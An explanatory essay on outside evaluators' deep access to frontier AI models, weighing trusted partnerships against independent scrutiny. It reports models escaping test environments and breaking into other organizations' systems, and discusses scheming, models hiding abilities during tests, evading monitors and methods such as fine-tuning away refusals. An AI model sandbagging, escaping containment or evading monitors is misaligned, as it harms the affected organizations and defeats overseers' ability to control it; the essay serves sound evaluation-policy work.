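# The case for limiting deep access to AI models to trusted partners

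## What deep access to an AI model is and who grants it

Deep access to an AI model is any access beyond sending inputs to a released model and reading its outputs. It can include the numbers that make up the model, its internal calculations, unreleased versions, training records, and conversations with the developer's staff. Outsiders ask for it to study how advanced models work or to check whether a model is dangerous. Developers are wary of granting it because the material contains trade secrets and could help someone steal the model or get around its safeguards. At the end of 2026, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly decide for themselves which outsiders get access and what they may see.

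### What is inside a model

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers in this calculation that training sets. Developers guard them closely, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with each input. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly, and training uses them to adjust the weights. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during or after training, and developers release only a few of the many they save.

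The public rarely uses a model on its own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system that a developer builds around it, with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. If a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, an outside tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge, the developer trained it to refuse, or a filter blocked the answer. An evaluator who can switch off the filter, or query a version without refusal training, can find out which explanation is right.

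*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the internals, but it can include much more than the public gets. An evaluator may query checkpoints before release, or a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and may read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. Querying an unreleased checkpoint counts as deep access, even though the method is black-box, because ordinary users can't do it.

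Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probability that the model assigned to each token. Suppose a model writes a particular dangerous passage once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage even once, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities (the logarithms of those token probabilities) can feed the passage to the model and add them up:

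log P(passage) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

One run gives the probability directly, which saves many runs when the behavior is rare. The result holds only for that exact wording, so a paraphrase needs its own calculation. Charnock and colleagues also place fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses, at this depth of access. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that refusals had hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model can do.

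White-box access gives the evaluator all of the model's activations and gradients and allows fine-tuning toward any goal. Researchers can use recorded activations to build probes, small classifiers that detect an internal pattern, such as one associated with dishonest answers. Gradients show which change to an input, or to the model's internal state, would most raise the chance of a harmful output, which the evaluator would otherwise have to guess. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have found harmful behavior that input-output testing missed entirely. The evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

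"Access to the weights" can mean that an evaluator receives a copy of them, or that the evaluator can only run computations on weights that stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues favor the second arrangement to reduce the risk of theft, and the white-box methods they list do not require a copy. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, as full access to weights, architecture and training data. People who argue about whether white-box access is safe may therefore have different arrangements in mind.

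Checkpoints also show when a problem began. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend), made this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It cited the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

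### Model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three aspects of access. The first is access to the model itself, and the second is information about the model, which they divide into training data, the configuration in which the model runs, the developer's own test methods and results, and its safety measures. How much a developer shares can vary greatly. For internal test results, for example, it might only assure an evaluator that its findings do not contradict the evaluator's own, as OpenAI once did for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Or it might share full reports and transcripts, which the evaluator could use to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

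Time is the third aspect. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

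More of one aspect of access can partly make up for less of another. For instance, an evaluator who is short on time can reach a firm result from fewer samples if they can see token probabilities. But a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off, remains very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has the entire training dataset. Similarly, an evaluator who has four days can make little use of a large stack of internal documents.

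From these aspects Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, assurances about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
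| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | Adds tool configurations and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward any goal, direct tests of the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, internal access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

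The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret that term, matching AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They acknowledge that others could read the code differently. On their reading, the few days that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even the lowest level. They still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, a judgment based more on safeguards that other industries use for auditors than on any long record of outsiders handling these models securely.

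Within the year, it became clear that the scheme was limited because it describes only access to a model, whereas some risks depend on the company around the model. Developers now use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, for much of their internal work. Whether an agent can do damage depends partly on who watches it and what it has permission to access. Even an evaluator with full access to a model, including its gradients, cannot tell from the model whether anyone at the company reads the alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company and have access to live systems, staff and documents similar to that of its employees.

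### Cooperative and adversarial purposes

People ask for deep access for different reasons. Some want to do cooperative research, which helps a developer find problems it would like to fix. Others want adversarial accountability, which means testing the developer's claims even when that goes against the developer's interest. In the full sense, this includes the power to establish and publish unwelcome facts without the developer's consent.

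The same experiment can serve a cooperative project or hold a developer to account, depending on who sets the question and who controls the result. Suppose a new model scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. An evaluator fine-tunes it on a handful of correct answers, and its score on the remaining questions rises far more than those few answers could explain. The model already had the knowledge, so the first score understated the danger. In a cooperative project, the evaluator reports this to the developer's safety team, which fixes the test and looks for the cause, and nobody else needs to be told. Now suppose the developer had already published the low score as its reason for releasing the model. An evaluator who runs the same experiment to check that reason, and who will publish the answer even if the developer objects, is holding the developer to account.

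OpenAI's pilot program for embedded evaluators, announced in November 2026, includes two kinds of work. Under the company's terms, as quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire, a firm that studies the internals of models, will analyze training runs mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo will instead test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, and will publish two reports. This fits Apollo's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which center on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

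Apollo's aim is adversarial, but it needs OpenAI's permission to report some of what it learns. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Who gets deep access

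Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) divides any decision about access into which part of the model to share, what kind of use to allow, and which group to admit. The groups given the deepest kinds of access are small. They include specialist government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Among nonprofits, METR has had the widest access. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The rest are commercial firms, including the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular and the consultancy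 Accenture, which works with Anthropic.

Developers make most of the decisions about deep access. The nonprofit Transluce, which also joined OpenAI's pilot, described the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce may ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff Transluce sends. Developers can also control what evaluators publish. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

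Public authorities have so far left much of this arrangement in place. The US government tests advanced models under a voluntary framework that the White House has not published (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Six AI companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but their accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Illinois goes further and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, though the developer still hires the auditor.

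The dispute is over whether developers should continue to decide who gets deep access. Anthropic gave one reason for keeping it narrow in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that material to chosen evaluators instead. Those who would limit deep access to trusted partners argue that only a vetted outsider, bound by contract and known to the developer, can handle such material without an unacceptable risk of theft or misuse. Their opponents want access that the developer does not control, because a company that can choose its examiners and edit what they publish can withhold the worst findings. A third view is that trusted partners should do the deepest technical work, while disclosure laws, whistleblowers and public testing provide the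 scrutiny that a partner cannot.

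## The argument for trusted partners only

Some mistakes with deep access are permanent. An evaluator who misreads a test can correct the report, but if a thief copies a model's weights from the evaluator's computer, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Advocates of limiting deep access to trusted partners conclude that a developer has to decide whom to trust before showing them anything.

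OpenAI and Anthropic describe policies that fit this position, but neither claims outright that deep access can exist only inside trusted relationships. The argument below is a reconstruction from developers' practice and the reasons they give for it. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Whoever copies a model's weights can keep, run and share them, and the developer cannot recall them.
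2. No lawsuit could repair the harm afterwards, so someone must screen recipients beforehand.
3. Screening and supervision work only for a small number of people.
4. Much of what an evaluator needs to know comes from the developer's staff, who speak candidly only to people they trust.
5. Developers can refuse access, and they will refuse anyone they do not trust.

The conclusion is that deep access will exist inside trusted relationships or not at all.

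The premise about lawsuits depends on the possible harm being far larger than what the people responsible could pay. Suppose a university group with a budget of $2 million loses a copy of a model, and a criminal uses it to cause $1 billion of damage. A court could order the group to pay, but could collect only what the group owns, and the criminal may live where no court can reach. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to make people careful when the possible harm is 500 times larger than anything they could pay. Checks on people and their security therefore have to replace the protection that damages provide in ordinary business.

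Giving outside evaluators deep access takes staff time, because someone at the developer has to set up their devices, watch how they use them, answer questions and read drafts. Each new team also brings passwords and computers that an attacker can target. Established evaluators attract attackers too. METR (2026) reported two near-misses that year, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

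Candor from staff matters most for risks that depend on the company's own practices. If a system for monitoring AI agents was off for a weekend, an evaluator might need weeks to discover this from the logs, while an engineer could tell them in a minute. But an engineer who expects the remark to appear in a newspaper will probably refer the evaluator to the press office instead.

Mowshowitz noted that no one was forcing OpenAI to start its pilot for embedded evaluators. OpenAI also decided how deep the access would go, even after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised "employee level" access. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the four participating organizations, also said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

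Because model weights could be stolen, someone must vet the people who get deep access, but it need not be the developer. A government could vet evaluators, much as it grants security clearances, and then require developers to admit them. Supporters can reply that the developer knows its own systems best and that its staff will not confide in someone the government sent. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the premises about candor and refusal.

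### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for outside testers. By default, OpenAI gives them models it intends to release. When an evaluation needs deeper access, such as to a helpful-only model or non-public information, OpenAI provides it under strict security. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it does this to protect confidential information and intellectual property and to check facts.

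Its sample contract terms suggest that some secrets need protection for longer than others. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Copied weights stay dangerous as long as the model can cause harm, while a schedule of test dates may be worthless within months. The premise that nobody can undo a leak is therefore a much better argument for strictly controlling some material than for controlling everything a partner sees.

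OpenAI also gave a practical reason for limiting what outsiders do. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it ran experiments to test whether a malicious actor could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, because few organizations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. OpenAI was about to publish the weights, so the obstacle was a shortage of computing power and skill, which public money could ease.

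Testing can also do harm without a leak. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of evaluations and handles requests to lower safeguards, after models escaped the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. These incidents are a reason to supervise evaluators even when the weights never leave the developer's servers.

Anthropic withholds some material because of the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. In October 2026, it cited information about computing power and training as examples. The evaluators who see the private material are meant to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risk. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems almost as well as it does. It also asks that they hold no equity in the company, so its idea of a trusted partner includes some financial distance from the developer.

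The two reasons support secrecy to different degrees. A method for getting past a model's safeguards could harm people who have never dealt with Anthropic, and no payment would undo that harm. If a rival learns how much computing power Anthropic used for a training run, the loss is mainly Anthropic's, and courts regularly award damages for stolen trade secrets. The premise about lawsuits is therefore much weaker for commercial information. When a developer removes a passage from a report, readers may not be able to tell which reason applied.

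A further difficulty, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. By contrast, an accountant who signs a company's accounts applies rules that other accountants know, so an outsider can rely on the signature without seeing every receipt. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment, and that even an honest evaluator's conclusions are no substitute for evidence that other researchers can examine.

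The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, comes closest to the premise about screening. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) recommended giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also recommended that assessors show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it. The Forum added that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with expertise in a field such as biology.

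A new organization would struggle under these rules, because the best evidence that it can handle sensitive material is a record of doing so. But the Frontier Model Forum does not present the shortage of trusted partners as permanent. It says accreditation standards are at an early stage and calls for secure testing environments and clear guidelines on access. If those arrive, developers should be able to safely admit more people.

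Its advice to share the minimum is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's aim of closing the gap between evaluators' knowledge and its own. A supporter of trusted partnerships could explain the difference by saying that a developer tells strangers as little as possible but tells established partners a great deal. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews before it admitted six METR employees to its offices, a number reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

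### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) had earlier proposed letting people use a model without giving it away, as an alternative to open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers and people use it through a cloud service. The developer restricts what they can do and stops them from getting around the restrictions by modifying the model or working out how it was built. People had usually copied software, but Shevlane also treated it as a tool they could use without having a copy.

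This supports the concern about copying, but it does not imply that access should be limited to a short list of trusted partners. When people use a model through a service the developer controls, the service's controls provide much of the protection, so the developer can admit people it barely knows, as ordinary chatbots do with millions of users. A partnership with an embedded evaluator depends much more on trusting the person, who reads internal documents and talks to staff.

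Others have used the same idea to argue for wider access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposed privileged structured access for researchers at universities and other labs outside industry, so that social scientists and ethicists could study commercial models too. It warned that such programs might entrench inequalities among researchers, and recommended common rules for granting access. It suggested that the National AI Research Resource, an American program that shares computing power and data with researchers, might be well placed to write those rules.

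Hurel and colleagues take a similar position on security, recommending that each evaluator get only the permissions and data the task needs, for a limited time, under standards shared with developers. They also say that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations. They accept that people with deep access need close control, but they want shared standards to replace much of the current reliance on personal trust.

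### Three senses of "only"

The claim that deep access can exist only inside trusted relationships is ambiguous. It could be a description of the present, a judgment about present conditions, or a statement of a limit that no law or invention could remove.

| Sense of "only" | What it claims | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| True of practice today | Developers now give deep access only to outsiders they have chosen | Developers can refuse, and do |
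| True until technology or law improves | Under present conditions, wider access would be too dangerous, too shallow or impossible to obtain | All five, as facts about the present |
| True in principle | No technology or law could make deep access work without the developer's trust | All five, as permanent facts |

The claim is largely right as a description of current practice for models whose weights are private. It does not apply to weights that anyone can download, since a student with enough computing power can study the model's activations and gradients without permission. The developer of such a model usually still controls the training records, the unreleased checkpoints and access to staff. But even an accurate description of the practice does not justify continuing it, because developers could be refusing outsiders for poor reasons.

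Developers' statements best support the claim about present conditions. The Frontier Model Forum has remarked that assessors are scarce and standards are at an early stage, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Someone who holds the position because of present conditions should be able to say what would change their mind, such as a secure facility that let researchers run experiments on weights without copying them.

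How much each premise matters depends on the kind of access, so an argument for restricting one kind may not justify restricting another. A researcher who runs computations on a developer's servers doesn't much need staff to be candid, so the case for keeping that researcher out rests on whether the servers can prevent theft and misuse. An embedded evaluator who interviews engineers may never have access to the weights, so the case for keeping that evaluator out depends mostly on candor and trade secrets.

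The position is much harder to defend as a claim of principle, because a legislature can take away a company's freedom to refuse. Illinois has already done so in part by requiring annual audits. The premise about copying would also be much weaker if outsiders could run their experiments but take away only approved results.

Of everything the argument relies on, candor from the developer's staff is the hardest to secure by law. A court can make an engineer answer a question but not suggest a better one. If an evaluator asks whether a monitor was running, the engineer can truthfully say yes without mentioning that nobody read its alerts. Some of this voluntary help may always depend on trust, which supports a permanent role for trusted partners in work that relies on staff. It does not show that outsiders need the developer's trust to study activations or training data.

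### What a partner stands to lose

Trust between a developer and an evaluator can rest on self-interest rather than good character. An evaluator who expects to come back next year has a reason to keep this year's secrets, and a simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how strong that reason can be.

Suppose an evaluator values continued access at V a year, counting research, reputation and income. It discounts the future by d, meaning that a benefit a year away is worth d times the same benefit now. If it breaks a confidence, it makes a one-off gain but gets no access in any later year. What it gives up is worth:

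dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d)

The evaluator keeps the information confidential as long as this sum exceeds the one-off gain from leaking it. With d = 0.9, the sum is 0.9V/0.1, or 9V, so an evaluator that values access at $1 million a year would turn down any gain below $9 million. A visitor who comes for a single project has no later access to lose, and only conscience and the contract discourage a leak. This helps to explain why a developer would prefer a few long-term partners to many short-term ones.

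The protection weakens quickly under less favorable assumptions. If the developer would detect only one breach in three, the expected loss falls from $9 million to $3 million. If the partnership has a 50 percent chance of ending each year for other reasons, the effective discount factor is 0.45 and the loss is only about $820,000. And if the weights would sell for $100 million, even a $9 million loss is too little to deter a sale. A developer would be unwise to rely on the relationship alone to protect its most valuable secrets, and has good reason to keep the weights on its own servers even with a long-standing partner.

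The same incentive also discourages the evaluator from publishing bad news. Suppose it finds that a model the developer is about to release hides some of its abilities during tests. If publishing the finding would end the partnership, the evaluator would lose $9 million, the same as if it had leaked a secret. It will publish only if the benefit to its mission or reputation is worth more than that to it. Even a one-in-five chance of losing the partnership means an expected loss of $1.8 million. The evaluator may therefore choose a safer question or soften a summary without the developer ever making a threat.

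OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. That removes one source of pressure, but the loss in this example is of future access, which such a promise does not cover. Even an unpaid evaluator can have a great deal to lose. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes for broader and deeper access in early 2027, on terms the two have yet to settle.

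Evaluators also have incentives to be honest. If an evaluator were known to keep quiet, its approval would reassure no one, and it would soon be useless even to the developer. Evaluators do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. However, one example doesn't show how often other evaluators decide against writing up such findings.

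Developers can punish leaks more heavily than bad news. Suppose an evaluator works with four developers and values each relationship at $1 million a year. On the assumptions above, a leak would alarm all four and cost the evaluator $36 million. After an unfavorable report, it might lose only the business of the developer concerned, worth $9 million. Having several clients therefore makes an evaluator more trustworthy with secrets and less dependent on any single company's goodwill. The advantage disappears if the other developers also regard a critical report as a betrayal.

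### Accountability through separate channels

Supporters of trusted partnerships can concede that partners make poor adversaries, because they want partners to find problems and help fix them, and want people who do not need the developer's goodwill to handle adversarial accountability. They argue that if a developer expects a partner to gather evidence against it, its lawyers will sit in on meetings, its staff will write less down and its managers will narrow or withdraw access. The public would then lose the partner's technical help without gaining a reliable watchdog.

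Transluce's position is close to part of this answer. It wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight, and it plans to continue its public research and incident investigations. But it also intends to publish a report on what it finds inside OpenAI, and it supports wider access for other researchers. It wants several channels of accountability to operate at once, including some inside AI companies.

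Developers also combine the two purposes. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as a way to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and says that they can report incidents. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that being allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under was an essential part of its work with OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have thus accepted some accountability within a partnership and still let the evaluators in.

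This counts against the prediction that any mixing of purposes will drive developers away, but it is a mild test. A harder test would be letting a partner publish confidential evidence over the company's objection, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has agreed to in its public terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October 2026, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A developer may tolerate criticism more easily when it knows it could have blocked publication.

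Separate channels also work poorly for facts that only a partner can see, such as the answer to Apollo's question about whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion. Someone who can only query the released model can find suspicious behavior, but cannot establish from the answers what the training rewarded. If a partner discovers such a problem and says nothing publicly, outsiders can learn of it only if an employee speaks up or a law requires the company to disclose it.

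A law could also require the partner to report certain dangers to a regulator. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published allow an outside tester to reveal confidential information when a law or court order requires it, as long as the tester tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Because the partner would have no choice, the developer would have less reason to treat the report as a betrayal. But the developer's staff would know that what they told the partner might reach the government, so the partnership could lose some of the candor that justified it.

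## The argument for scrutiny the developer does not control

Critics of trusted partnerships object mainly to the developer's control over the evaluator. A company that chooses who examines it, which questions they study and what they must cut from their reports can shape the published findings without asking anyone to lie. It can also choose a different evaluator next time if it dislikes the result.

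The choice of evaluator can mislead the public even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose five equally competent organizations would put the chance that a model could evade its monitors at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, because they use different methods and nobody yet knows which is best. A developer that has read their earlier reports can guess which will give the lowest figure. If it hires that one, the public sees only the 2 percent estimate, although the average of the five is 6 percent. Control over what gets tested can have a similar effect. A developer that has doubts about one monitoring system can invite an evaluator to test only the others, and the evaluator can then accurately report that every system it tested worked.

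Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho made an early version of the case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They compared audits in finance, environmental regulation and health, and argued that efforts to hold algorithm developers accountable had neglected third parties. They concluded that audits were unlikely to produce accountability without sustained attention to the institutions around them, which decide, for example, who picks the auditor and who sees the results.

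METR's first evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, in early 2023, show how little an evaluator can do when the developer settles those matters. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements. As it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to describe the work as an audit. METR can now publish, subject to redactions, but it still relies heavily on developers' cooperation. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

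In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz gave a more recent example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. A victim might notice a break-in but would probably need the developer's records to find out why a model had done it.

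### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, responded with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions that the signatories think an embedded evaluation needs to be credible.

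One condition is that the evaluator be independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should disclose its conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. But the signatories let the company choose the evaluator, so a developer could meet this condition and still hire the organization it expects to be most lenient.

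The condition on differing viewpoints partly corrects this. Companies should embed several organizations and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. In the example above, a developer that hired the evaluators who estimated 2 and 8 percent and let both publish would at least show readers how uncertain the estimate was. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and in October 2026 it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, but readers will be able to compare findings only if at least two organizations study the same risk.

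The signatories' demands on transparency would take the most power from developers. Under these demands, evaluators could speak directly to a company's board and publish their methods, findings and evidence, along with the terms they worked under. The company could remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to approve what outside testers publish gives it much more control than this process would. Still, a developer can describe much of what it knows about training as intellectual property, and the signatories do not say who would settle disputes over whether an interest is critical. So far, evaluators have had to negotiate these matters with each company.

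Protection from retaliation covers evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions or use reasonable methods the company dislikes. The signatories mention funding that would continue after a critical report and safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests the German inspection bodies known as TÜV as one model for such funding. But secure funding would not protect an evaluator from losing access. A company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, which makes this form of retaliation hard to prove.

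The last condition requires more trust from developers. Embedded evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk candidly with staff one to one. Supporters of trusted partnerships could readily accept this, since they also think evaluators learn a great deal from candid staff.

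All five conditions are thus compatible with partnership. Those on independence, transparency and retaliation would limit what a developer can do to its partner, while employee-level access would deepen the partnership. The signatories think even a well-designed partnership is not enough. They call embedding "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" wider oversight, and also want more public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

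Others put more weight on scrutiny from outside the partnership. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says even the US government's testing is not independent of industry influence, and calls for research capacity outside the industry that would also study issues such as privacy and information integrity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

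### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum had already written a standard called AEF-1, or Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, to which METR's staff contributed. Among other things, it requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. The signatories of the open letter cite early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks.

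The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and careers that connect the Forum's members to the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the organizations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if BP and Shell had similar ties to a group that inspected them.

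On this view, an evaluator is independent if a reasonable outsider would believe it is free from undue influence. Bak-Coleman cites in support METR's own policy, under which staff consider whether a reasonable person who knew the full details of a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. The argument therefore does not need an example of a distorted finding, and Bak-Coleman does not offer one in the November essay. The argument also does not specify the direction of any distortion. An evaluator whose funders own shares in a developer might go easy on it, but funders who fear a catastrophe from AI might prefer alarming results. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism.

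People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded with a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examined the standard for gaps. The standard's checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or hope to start one next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

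Bak-Coleman found a case in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but "No" was still the correct answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. The case shows a gap in the standard, although METR did not use it to hide anything.

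AEF-1 has another gap. It forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter in a comparable case. They let someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion of a guideline, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

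The objection about future access is harder to answer by drafting a better checklist. Bak-Coleman describes an imaginary evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no further invitations. A stricter checklist could require the evaluator to disclose the job talks. But nearly every evaluator hopes for another invitation, so disclosing that hope would not help readers tell a reliable evaluator from an unreliable one. Someone would have to take the decision about renewing access away from the developer, or at least limit the reasons it could give for refusing.

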